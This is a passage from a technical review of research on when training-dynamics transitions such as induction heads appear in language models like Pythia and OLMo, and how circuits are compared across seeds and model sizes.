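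The third change of state, for example, came at 72,000 ± 2,200 steps at 14 million parameters and 69,000 ± 2,100 at 31 million. Calculated from these rounded figures, the 90 per cent interval for the difference is about 1,300 to 4,700 steps. With a margin of 5,000 steps, the two sizes count as equivalent even though a standard test would find a significant difference between them. They would not count as equivalent if the margin were 3,000 steps.

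Experimenters have to set the margin before they look at the dates, because the verdict depends on it. A good margin is based on the hypotheses being tested. Suppose one hypothesis is that the number of tokens sets the timing and another is that training compute does. Pythia-410M uses about 3.5 times as much compute per token as Pythia-160M, so the second hypothesis predicts that it will make the transition after less than a third as many tokens. A margin of 20 per cent would easily separate the two. The margin should also be larger than the noise floor, and a margin of 200 steps is pointless if the checkpoints are a thousand steps apart.

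The margin determines how many runs are necessary. If two sizes really have the same average date, and s is the standard deviation between runs of one size, an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence takes roughly

n = 17 × (s / Δ)²

runs of each size. For a spread of 3,000 steps and a margin of 5,000, that is six or seven runs. For the spread of 24,100 steps at 410 million parameters, the same margin would take about 400. With one run per size, as in the study by Tigges and colleagues, the spread itself is unknown and has to come from other runs.

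For more than two sizes, a trend is easier to interpret than a test of every pair. If T is the transition step and N the number of parameters, the researcher can fit

log T = a + b · log N

and test whether b is close enough to zero. With b = −0.1, a model ten times larger makes the transition about 21 per cent earlier. The mean dates of the second change of state give b ≈ −0.33 for the four smaller sizes, which would halve the date for each tenfold increase in size. Adding the 410-million-parameter runs changes b to about −0.11. A slope that depends so heavily on one size isn't a reliable forecast for larger models.

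### The order of transitions

Two models can acquire abilities in the same order but at very different steps. If one model makes five transitions at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, and another makes each of them three times as late, their rank correlation is still 1 because it compares only the order.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquired abilities. Four were Pythia models, and the others came from the OLMo and LLM360 families, which use different training data. The 91 tasks included copying a string, forming plurals, translating words and doing arithmetic. Some combined two simpler tasks, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. The team dated each ability to the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80 per cent.

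Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, then simple changes to words, then translation, and finally the harder tasks. The absolute timing varied between models.

This agreement doesn't seem to require a shared corpus. The six pairs within Pythia, whose models were trained on the same text in the same order, have almost exactly the same average correlation as all 45 pairs. Size may matter more. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with one billion parameters, has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

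Part of the agreement may reflect which tasks the models learn rather than when they learn them. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. Models of similar size tend to fail at the same hard tasks, and these shared failures raise the correlation but are not evidence about timing. Calculating the correlation only for tasks that both models learned would remove this effect.

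The correlation also depends on how each ability is dated. When the team instead used the point where a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this alternative is misleading because a weak model can reach half of its best score while still doing badly. The objection is fair, but a fixed threshold has the opposite bias. An easy task tends to cross 80 per cent before a hard one even if both start to improve at the same step, so the correlation may partly reflect that the same tasks are hard for different models.

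Abilities may appear in a common order because some depend on others. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than the simpler tasks it consists of. In three cases it appeared before both simpler tasks, so the dependence isn't strict.

The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, and induction heads had probably formed in every model before the first interval ended. The study therefore concerns the order of later abilities. A stable order would help predict which ability a large model acquires next, but predicting the training step at which it appears also requires knowing how quickly that model acquires abilities.

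### Later changes in smaller models

Nishida and colleagues found signs that small models move through such a sequence more slowly. They measured which training text moves a model most directly towards its final weights. If θₜ is the list of weights at step t and θ* is the list at the end of training, the contribution of a batch is the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to the end:

contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

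The team estimated how much each text contributed to this reduction in six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At 410 million parameters and above, difficult text contributed more in the middle of training, although the effect was weaker in the largest model. At 70 and 160 million parameters, the shift towards difficult text came only near the end of training. All six models saw the data in the same order, so the later shift in the smaller models was not due to difficult text reaching them later.

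Scientific and technical text showed a similar delay. In the larger models, it was common among the least useful examples earlier in training and less common later. In the two smallest models, its share of the least useful examples was still rising near the end of training. Runs with additional seeds at 160 and 410 million parameters showed the same contrast, except for one of the unstable runs, so it probably isn't due to a single seed. For the most useful examples, no single pattern held at all six sizes.

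The team suggests that smaller models pass through the same phases more slowly and may not finish them before training ends. This fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that n-gram phases came earlier in training in larger Pythia models. It fits less well with *PolyPythias*, where changes of state came later on average at 410 million parameters than at 160 million. These studies measure different things, so larger models may not go through every transition sooner.

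The measure also depends on the checkpoint chosen as the endpoint. Replacing the final weights of Pythia-1.4B with those from step 70,000 produced a ranking of examples that had a slightly negative correlation with the original. With the weights from step 30,000, the correlation was −0.55. A late shift in a small model could therefore reflect its distance from the chosen endpoint as well as its stage of development. Repeating the analysis of Pythia-410M with several earlier endpoints would help separate the two. If its shift towards difficult text stayed at the same step, the delay in smaller models would be stronger evidence that size affects the timing.

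## Changing the data or the recipe to see whether the transition moves

Comparing existing runs can provide evidence against some causes, but it can't separate the effects of factors that the runs share. Agreement between runs is therefore only correlational evidence about what sets the timing. To identify a cause, a researcher has to change one of the shared factors, retrain the model and see whether the transition moves.

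The test is stronger if the researcher predicts the shift beforehand. Researchers can reasonably date a transition in several ways, and someone who has already seen the curves can often find one that shows a shift and another that doesn't. Predicting the size of the shift also helps distinguish between explanations. Suppose a transition happens at step 2,000 with a batch of 256 sequences. If the model has to train on a certain amount of text, doubling the batch should move the transition to step 1,000. If it needs a certain number of weight updates, the transition should stay at step 2,000. A transition at step 1,550 would count against both.

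### What each change can establish

| Change | What a shift would show | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the same text | The particular order affects the timing | Shuffling documents before packing also changes which repeats share a sequence, so it is better to shuffle the finished sequences |
| Remove or repeat selected examples | Those examples speed up or slow down the transition | The amount of text changes too, so a control run should remove or repeat the same number of random examples |
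| Change the frequency of a pattern | That statistic of the corpus matters | Text selected for one pattern usually differs in topic and style as well |
| Change the corpus | Some property of the corpus matters | The result can't identify which property |
| Change the batch size | The recipe matters | Steps and tokens can't both stay the same |
| Change the context length | The recipe matters, or the number of repeats within reach does | A longer context does both at once |
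| Change the warm-up | The learning-rate schedule matters | A longer warm-up also reduces the total learning by any given step |

Changing the corpus is the broadest of these tests. Models trained on the Pile and on DCLM form induction heads at different times, but the two corpora differ in too many ways to tell why. Changing the warm-up is a much narrower test, because the model still reads the same text at every step.

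A transition that doesn't move is evidence too, provided that the checkpoints are close enough together to reveal a shift of the expected size.

### A formula for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size and context length in small GPT-2 models, which they trained on a billion tokens of web text. They used batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. Induction heads did not form at all with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. For the other models, a simple formula fitted the timing:

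U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here U is the training step at which the prefix-matching score starts to climb, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context length in tokens. T is a constant, the same for every model. The team estimated it and the two exponents by fitting a straight-line relationship between the logarithms:

log U = 13.26 − 0.37 log B − 0.62 log C

T is therefore e^13.26, or about 574,000.

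For a batch of 16 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, 16^0.37 is 2.79 and 1,024^0.62 is 73.5. Their product is 205, so the formula puts the transition at step 574,000 / 205, or about 2,800. Each step covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, which gives a token count of 46 million. (The paper also gives T as 750,000. That doesn't match the fitted value of 13.26, and it would move the transition to about step 3,660.)

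According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23 per cent but increases the number of tokens by 55 per cent. Doubling the context length reduces the steps by 35 per cent and increases the tokens by 30 per cent.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and observed token counts, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts are a number of steps multiplied by B × C, which varies enormously between runs, so even a formula that predicted the same step for every run would have produced a strong correlation. The team also ran a better test, repeatedly fitting the formula to 28 of their 35 models and predicting the transition step for the other seven. The formula explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation in that step. This is close to predicting the transition in advance, although the seven models had settings similar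 to those of the other 28.

The exponents also depend on the measure. When the team dated the transition by how often the model correctly completed a repeated sequence, the exponents were 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context length.

### How firmly the results exclude model size

The 35 models had between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest was about 140 times the size of the smallest, although Aoyama and colleagues describe the range as more than three orders of magnitude. They trained 29 of the models, with up to 350 million parameters each, and the other six were Pythia models.

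To test for an effect of size, the team added a factor of P^θ to the formula, where P is the number of parameters. The best estimate of θ was −0.003, so they concluded that the timing doesn't depend on model size.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for θ runs from −0.13 to 0.125. For a model ten times larger, this is consistent with a transition anywhere from 26 per cent earlier to 33 per cent later. Over the full range of sizes, the largest model could take anywhere from about half to almost twice as many steps as the smallest. The result is good evidence against a strong effect of size, but it doesn't show that the timing is the same at every size.

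The evidence is also more limited for large models. Every model tested above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with the same batch size, context length and data order. The formula predicts a transition near step 400 in these models, but the nearest public checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512.

### Three seeds and six configurations

The team then trained six of the configurations with two more seeds. The averages in the paper appear to be base-10 logarithms of the transition step, so the table below shows them converted to steps, alongside the steps that the formula predicts.

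| Batch size | Context length | Predicted step | Average step over three seeds | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

Changing the seed moved the transition by a few per cent, or about 15 per cent with short contexts, whereas changing the settings moved it 25-fold. Over this range of settings, the recipe matters far more than the seed. Three runs per configuration give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds, but that estimate would have to be many times too small to change this conclusion.

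The table also shows that the formula cannot fit every batch size with a single exponent. Increasing the batch from 16 to 128 reduced the number of steps by 70 per cent, but increasing it from 128 to 512 reduced the number by only 16 per cent. When the team refitted the formula to these runs, the exponent for batch size rose from 0.37 to 0.47, so its value depends on which batch sizes are in the data.

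A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which is the estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the effect levels off because, beyond some batch size, this estimate is already good and more text adds little. The transition times in the large-batch runs are approximate, however, because the checkpoints are far apart.

Very long contexts might even delay the transition. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this in runs with a batch of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. A longer context supplies more text per step and more repeats, but it also gives the head more positions to search. Zucchet and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that longer contexts delay learning in an artificial recall task. Aoyama and colleagues don't know whether the same thing happened in their runs or whether the reversal is systematic. The formula is therefore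 least reliable at the large batches and long contexts that modern models use.

### What the effect of batch size means for the data

With a context of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 made induction heads form in a quarter of the steps, but after about 430 million tokens instead of 53 million. All these models trained on the same sample of text, so the data alone can't set the timing.

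The corpus may still have a large effect on the timing of the transition when the recipe is fixed, but the token count at which the transition occurs depends on both. Olsson and colleagues found a window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would probably have moved if they had trained the same models with a different batch size. If two labs report different token counts for induction heads, their batch sizes and context lengths are the first things to compare.

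Given this result, calling the induction-head transition "data-determined" can mean at most that the corpus sets its timing for a given recipe.

### How often and how reliably word pairs repeat

Aoyama and colleagues also varied two statistics of repetition in the training text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is one third. Of those three, only the last "the" is followed by the same word as an earlier "the", so the reliability is also one third.

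The team generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of the web and set these two values in the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations, with a context of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed only when the combination was high enough, with an approximate boundary of

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the reliability had to be about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.5, about 0.20 was enough.

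Reliability mattered more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the two values swapped, but only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense because an induction head copies what followed a token last time, which is usually wrong if repeated tokens rarely have the same successor.

Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only if the artificial language also had groups of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural languages do.

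The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that the team used for the main experiment, the frequency averages 0.17 and the reliability only 0.07. That is well below the boundary, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 did form induction heads. One possible reason is that the artificial text had the same repetition rate throughout, whereas some natural documents repeat themselves constantly. These documents aren't visible in an average over the whole corpus, but they may be largely responsible for the induction heads.

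These experiments test whether induction heads form, and the team deliberately did not study timing in them. The evidence on timing still comes from the team's test on natural text, where more repetition made the climb steeper but did not detectably change when it started.

### Tracing induction heads to training examples

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* supports the idea that a minority of repetitive documents has a large effect. The team retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original seeds and data order, and saved many more checkpoints around the transition. In each model, they chose a strong induction head and measured how much it directly raised the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences. If f is this measure, the estimated influence of a training sequence z is

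influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and ∇f is the gradient of f, both taken over only the weights of the chosen head. Training moves the weights against ∇L(z), so the influence is positive if learning to predict z also makes the head better at copying. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Inverting H exactly would take too much compute, so the team used an approximation.

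They scored every sequence that each model read in a window around the transition, which came to between 819,200 and 1,228,800 sequences per model. The top 10 per cent accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of these sequences were highly repetitive, including XML files with recurring tags, LaTeX, program code and strings of repeated nonsense.

An influence score is an estimate, so the team tested it by retraining. In some runs, they cancelled the gradients of the most influential sequences, at most about a tenth of those in the window. Induction heads then formed later or more weakly. In other runs, they inserted extra copies of the influential sequences, and the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random sequences had little effect. The in-context learning score rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

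The altered runs eventually reached about the same induction scores as the others, so the selected examples changed the pace of the transition but were not essential to it. Simple repetition doesn't fully explain their effect, because when the team added sequences with matching repeated pairs and triples of tokens, these helped less than the sequences with the highest influence scores.

Another experiment tested the effect of order. For steps 1,400 to 1,500, the team replaced the influential sequences with influential ones from earlier or later in training. The replacements were effective whichever part of training they came from, and more effective than random sequences. This is good evidence that induction heads don't depend on particular documents appearing at a particular point in training, but it isn't a full test of data order because the rest of the text stayed where it was.

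The induction score also kept rising when the team cancelled the gradients of 95 per cent of the sequences in the window, which left about 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each Pythia batch. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, the transition would take about three times as many steps if every batch in training were that small. The smaller batch should therefore slow the transition without preventing it, which is consistent with the rising score.

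To test whether the findings carried over to other model sizes, the team used a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential sequences in the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters. They wrote these patterns into programs that generated new text, and inserted the text into the training of all four models. By the end of the window, the induction scores were 10 to 16 per cent higher than without the added text, so text based on the smallest model's influential sequences also helped the larger models. But a higher score at a fixed step doesn't show how many steps earlier the transition happened, or whether it began earlier at all. The added text might only have made the scores rise faster once they began to rise, as repetition did in the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues.

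In the unaltered runs, the chosen head reached a score of 0.43 by about step 2,000 in the 14-million-parameter model and 0.51 by about step 800 in the 160-million-parameter model. The larger model was much faster by this measure, although both read the same text in the same order. Aoyama and colleagues dated the start of the climb, so both results could be right if larger models start at about the same step and then climb faster. But each size had only one set of starting weights, and the comparison follows one head per model. A single head is a less reliable guide in the larger model, where some heads lost their induction behaviour after an intervention while others gained it.

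The end of the learning-rate warm-up can't have triggered the larger model's transition, because the warm-up lasts until step 1,430 and the model's score shows that the transition was well advanced by step 800.

### A critical density of examples

Induction heads benefit from repeats in almost any text, but many abilities depend on much rarer material. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can choose the country it has seen more often, always choose the country in the same position, or compare the areas.

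To find out which strategy a model used, the team fitted a regression that predicted its answers from the countries' frequency in the training text, their position in the question and their true areas. They then measured how much worse the predictions became without each factor. For the small-model experiments, they trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, using three seeds per setting. They replaced part of the natural text with sentences that compared two countries and gave the right answer.

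| Share of comparison sentences | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps |

The total amount of text stayed the same, so the difference came from the density of examples, which affected both whether and when the models learned to compare areas. Density had almost no effect on the first phase, in which reliance on frequency peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000 in every setting. Different transitions in the same run can therefore depend on different statistics of the corpus.

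Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a critical density below which the correct method never appears. Their experiment places it between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. The length of training might also explain part of the effect. If a model needed a fixed number of examples to learn the method, a model with 0.01 per cent would need ten times as many steps as one with 0.1 per cent, or about 25,000. Longer training at the lower density would show whether models never learn the method or only learn it late.

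The team also changed how often the models saw each country. Natural text mentions a few countries very often and most of them rarely. When the team made the frequencies roughly equal, the first phase weakened and the correct method appeared earlier. This test is less controlled than adding comparison sentences, because selecting text about rarely mentioned countries also changes the topics in the training data.

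### The same task in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues then tested whether the phases also occur in larger models trained on natural text, using four OLMo-2 models whose training data had no added comparison sentences. All four relied first on frequency and then on position, as the small models had. On the question about area, the models with one and seven billion parameters never began to use the correct method. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use it after about one trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

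For this ability, model size seems to affect both whether and when the transition happens. This could still be consistent with the results for induction heads. Even a small model can build an induction head, but to compare countries by area, a model must have stored each country's area, and natural text rarely compares two countries directly.

The 13-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models learned the method after almost the same amount of training compute. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 7.8 × 10²² operations for the first and 7.7 × 10²² for the second. But the timing can't be explained by compute alone, because the seven-billion-parameter model would then have learned the method after about 1.9 trillion tokens, and it trained for longer than that without learning it. With only two transitions to compare, the match may also be a coincidence.

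The experiments with small models show that the density of examples can make a transition appear or move. The OLMo-2 comparison can't test this because nobody retrained those models on different data, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence about data at that scale. The comparison also has only one run per size, so the effect of the seed is unknown.

### Predicting the shift from the structure of the data

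A theory that uses the structure of the data to predict a shift would be more useful than a formula fitted to earlier runs. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) develops such a theory for an artificial language. The language's grammar sets the order of the parts of speech, and other rules specify which properties each thing can have. For example, a man can be tall and can walk, but a telephone can't.

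The team trained transformers on tasks in this language, such as putting scrambled sentences back in order. Performance on these narrower tasks suddenly began to improve once the models had learned the grammar and the rules about properties. The training program generated new sentences at every step, so a particular document arriving at the right moment can't explain the sudden improvement.

To explain the timing, they compared learning to percolation, in which separate clusters in a network join into one large cluster. Each thing and each property is a point in the network, and each pairing the model has learned links two points. At first, the links form many small clusters. Past a critical number of links, one cluster abruptly grows to include much of the network. A model could then use shared properties to work out which things belong to the same class, and so which other pairings are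 likely to be valid.

The mathematics of random networks gives an estimate of the critical number. For n things and m properties with randomly placed links, it is about

√(n × m)

In the team's standard language, each class has 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the critical number is √(90 × 1,800), or about 400 links. That is less than 2 per cent of the 24,300 valid pairings in the class. With four times as many properties, the critical number would double. Converting this number into a training step also requires knowing how often each pairing appears in training and how many appearances the model needs to learn one.

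Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicted how the transition shifted when they changed the regularities of the data. This is strong evidence that the structure of the data can affect timing, at least in a language whose rules the researchers wrote. To make the same prediction for a natural corpus, they would have to decide what counts as a thing, a property and a link, then count the links in billions of words.

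## Comparing the circuits behind the transition

We can correctly forecast when a transition will happen without knowing which circuit will form. Two runs might both learn to copy repeated text at step 1,500, one with a single strong induction head in an early layer and the other with four weaker ones in later layers. Whether these count as the same circuit depends on how closely they have to match.

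### Levels of sameness

| Level | Two circuits match if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Head index | Heads with the same layer and number do the work | List the heads |
| Relative depth | The heads lie about equally far through the network | Divide each head's layer by the number of layers |
| Function of each part | Both circuits contain heads that do the same jobs | Measure what each head attends to and what fails without it |
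| Algorithm | The parts work together in the same way | Test which parts depend on which others |
| Response to intervention | Disabling corresponding parts changes the output equally | Predict the effects in one run from those in the other |

Trott proposes a similar list that also covers whether the parts develop at similar points in training and whether they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

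Between runs with independent starting weights, a matching head index means nothing. All the heads in a layer read the same input x, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

Swapping the weights of heads 3 and 7 in a layer only changes the order in which their outputs are summed, so the model still computes the same function. The 12 heads in a layer of Pythia-160M have about 479 million possible orders, and nothing in training favours one over another. Runs that share their starting weights are an exception. Head 3 starts out identical in Pythia-160M and its data-seed runs, so if it takes on the same role in all of them, the starting weights probably contributed.

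Relative depth is more informative, because each layer builds on the ones before it. But an induction head only needs a previous-token head in some earlier layer, so the two can sit at many different depths. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found one exceptionally strong previous-token head in each of three models. It was just past the middle of a GPT-2 model but only about a quarter of the way through Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

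To establish a head's function, researchers need to know both what it attends to and what happens when it is removed. When Xu removed three induction heads from Pythia-1B, accuracy on a copying test fell from 4.05 to 0.25 per cent. Removing eight different heads, all previous-token heads, lowered it to zero. Because both removals reduced accuracy, the ablations alone could not distinguish the two parts of the circuit.

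Models can also implement the same algorithm with different numbers of heads. Two highly specialised heads did almost all the copying in OLMo-1B, whereas Pythia-1B spread it over 6 to 11 heads.

Two models may give the same answers and still respond differently when corresponding parts are disabled. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained five tiny transformers to track nested brackets, and their outputs were almost identical. McCann matched the parts of the other four models to those of the first, then used the first model to predict how much disabling each of ten parts would harm the others. The predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. Some of the disagreement may come from poor matching, since the models' weights still differed greatly after they were matched.

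### Finding and matching the heads

A comparison starts with two checkpoints from each run, one just before the transition and one just after. Heads whose behaviour changes between them are candidates for the circuit. Final checkpoints are a poor substitute, because heads can change roles between the transition and the end of training.

A screen then ranks all the heads by how strongly they attend to the position that matters. With one target position in a text of T tokens, Xu's measure is

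selectivity = attention to the target × (T − 1)

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it scores at least 50. In a 256-token text, a score of 50 means that about 20 per cent of the head's attention goes to the correct token.

A head's attention pattern only suggests what the head does, so the next step is to disable the candidate heads and measure how much the ability declines. Ablation replaces a head's output with zero or an average. Patching replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, or with its behaviour at another checkpoint, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns. Candidates should be disabled together as well as separately. In one small model that Xu trained to retrieve a code word, removing four heads at once lowered accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while removing only the most important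 one lowered it to 60 per cent.

To match heads across runs, researchers describe each head by a list of measurements, such as how much it attends to the previous token, repeated tokens and the start of the text. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. The measurements should not include the test that identified the circuit. If researchers pick the heads with the highest induction scores in both runs and then pair them by induction score, the circuits will appear to match even if the heads otherwise behave differently.

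Even in pure noise, the best pairing shows some similarity, because there are so many pairings to choose from. McCann looked for the reordering of 512 coordinates that best aligned two Pythia runs. That reordering fitted about 7 per cent better than the original order, which is the same improvement the best reordering of random data would give.

Any overlap therefore needs a comparison with chance. If two circuits have a and b heads in a layer of n heads, random choice would give them

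a × b / n

heads in common in that layer, and the total is the sum over layers. Suppose a model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each run's circuit has six heads. Random choice from the whole model gives an expected overlap of 36 / 144 = 0.25 heads. If both circuits have two heads in each of the same three layers, the expected overlap is 3 × 4 / 12 = 1. A single shared head would look meaningful by the first calculation, although the agreement in depth already explains it.

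### Random controls that vary

To show that particular heads matter, researchers also ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Xu originally used one random set per model. In Pythia-1B, ablating that set raised accuracy on the copying test from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. Eight further sets gave accuracies from 0.65 to 28.3 per cent, averaging 8 per cent. Xu tested several explanations for the increases, but none held up.

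This variation could create a false difference between runs. Suppose two seeds of Pythia-1B had equivalent circuits and a researcher used one random set for each. If the control accuracy were 28 per cent in one run and 0.65 per cent in the other, the circuit would seem far more specific in the first run. The control was much steadier in OLMo-1B, where the eight new sets gave between 0.75 and 1.95 per cent, close to the baseline of 1 per cent. A control that works well in one model may therefore be unreliable in another.

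The induction circuit still stood out in Pythia-1B. Ablating all 11 of its heads reduced accuracy to zero, which was lower than with any of the nine random sets. A permutation test measures how unusual such a result is:

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random sets)

With nine sets, p can't be lower than 0.10, however important the circuit is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. Xu recommends at least five sets when the control has a large or unexpected effect. Five are enough to show that the effect varies, but too few for this test.

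### One model with many circuits

The search for a circuit introduces error too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five fully trained Pythia models. The models' task was to complete a repeated sequence of words, which relies on induction heads. The circuits were found with ACDC, a program that tests the connections between a model's components one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output.

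They divided words into four groups by frequency in the Pile and added a control that mixed the groups. They ran the search three times per model for each condition, sampling new words each time. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets of connections, where 1 means identical sets.

| Model | Same condition, repeated search | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
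| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Even with the model and condition fixed, two searches of Pythia-1.4B produced circuits that shared well under half of their combined connections. Yet a circuit from one search reached 99 to 102 per cent of the original accuracy on the prompts of another. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If information can reach the output by several routes, ACDC can remove any of them as long as another remains, and small differences between prompts determine which one it keeps.

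This variation arises without any change in training seed, so it limits what a comparison between seeds can show. Even if two runs of Pythia-1.4B had equivalent circuits and a researcher matched their heads perfectly, the measured overlap would probably be only about 0.39. If the overlap between runs were lower than the overlap between repeated searches, that would be some evidence that the circuits really differ.

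In all five models, circuits from different conditions overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated searches of the same condition, and the difference was statistically reliable. To test whether this difference affected how the circuits worked, the team added the connections found in only one condition to the core that all five shared. These connections helped in the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own, so there was little sign that the circuits worked differently.

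The team also checked that their method could detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of the models, direct ablations had shown that these two behaviors relied on different components, and the method correctly found a different circuit for each.

Repeating the search reduces the error. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, connections found in three or more of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the shared core lacked. When comparing seeds, it would make sense to repeat the search several times in each run and keep only the connections that most searches find.

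The test of the circuit must also use only the connections the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, which lets unselected parts of the model contribute. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. This inflation can make an incomplete circuit look as good as a complete one and hide a real difference between runs.

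### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia runs

Trott's study is the most direct comparison of when a type of head appears and where. It covers nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Trott fed them sentences from ten English stories and gave each head the score

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to token j. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott tracked the highest score in each model.

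The score began to climb near step 1,000 (about two billion tokens), regardless of seed. A smooth curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation across all runs and checkpoints, which leaves little for seed and size to explain. The curves of two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they differed in size.

In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The earlier start could be partly due to the faster rise, because Trott dated the start by how fast the score was rising, and a steeper curve reaches any given rate sooner.

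Twelve of the 16 checkpoints also fall within the first 1,000 steps and only four cover the rest of training, so two seeds could finish the climb thousands of steps apart without the study detecting it. The evidence for shared timing is therefore much stronger for the start of the transition than for its end. As in every comparison of Pythia seeds, the runs also shared a learning-rate warm-up that was still in progress when the climb began.

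The heads' locations varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, previous-token attention tended to be stronger in the middle layers than in later ones, but the layer with the strongest head varied between runs.

The finding about location is less secure than the one about timing. When Trott replaced the score with the ratio of previous-token attention to a token's attention to itself, the timing results stayed essentially the same, but the location results changed. Trott also didn't disable any heads, so the study shows that the models share a pattern of attention, but not whether the heads play the same part in each model's predictions.

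### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

Attention patterns can be misleading even when they change at the right time. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's internal representations of "lamb" in two sentences, then tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

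The Pythia models' performance improved sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, the 14-million-parameter model explained 15 per cent of the variation in ratings, which was almost its final level. Larger models kept improving, and Pythia-410M finished at 52 per cent.

In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 started attending to the clarifying word as performance improved. By the end of training, one of them put an average of 76 per cent of its attention on that word. However, the clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head would also have attended to it.

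Rivière and Trott therefore added words between the clarifying word and the ambiguous one, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and tried clarifying words that were different parts of speech. The heads in the small model were sensitive to these changes, while several heads in Pythia-410M kept attending to the right word. The small model's heads may be mainly previous-token heads, which formed in the same layer in some of Trott's runs. A head can still matter for a task without being specific to it, since disabling the candidate heads made the models worse at interpreting ambiguous words, especially the small one.

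They repeated the analysis of development in every seed of Pythia-14M and reproduced the main results. This is further evidence that the timing is regular at that size, but not that the same circuit resolves the ambiguity in each run.

### A retrieval task learned by six seeds

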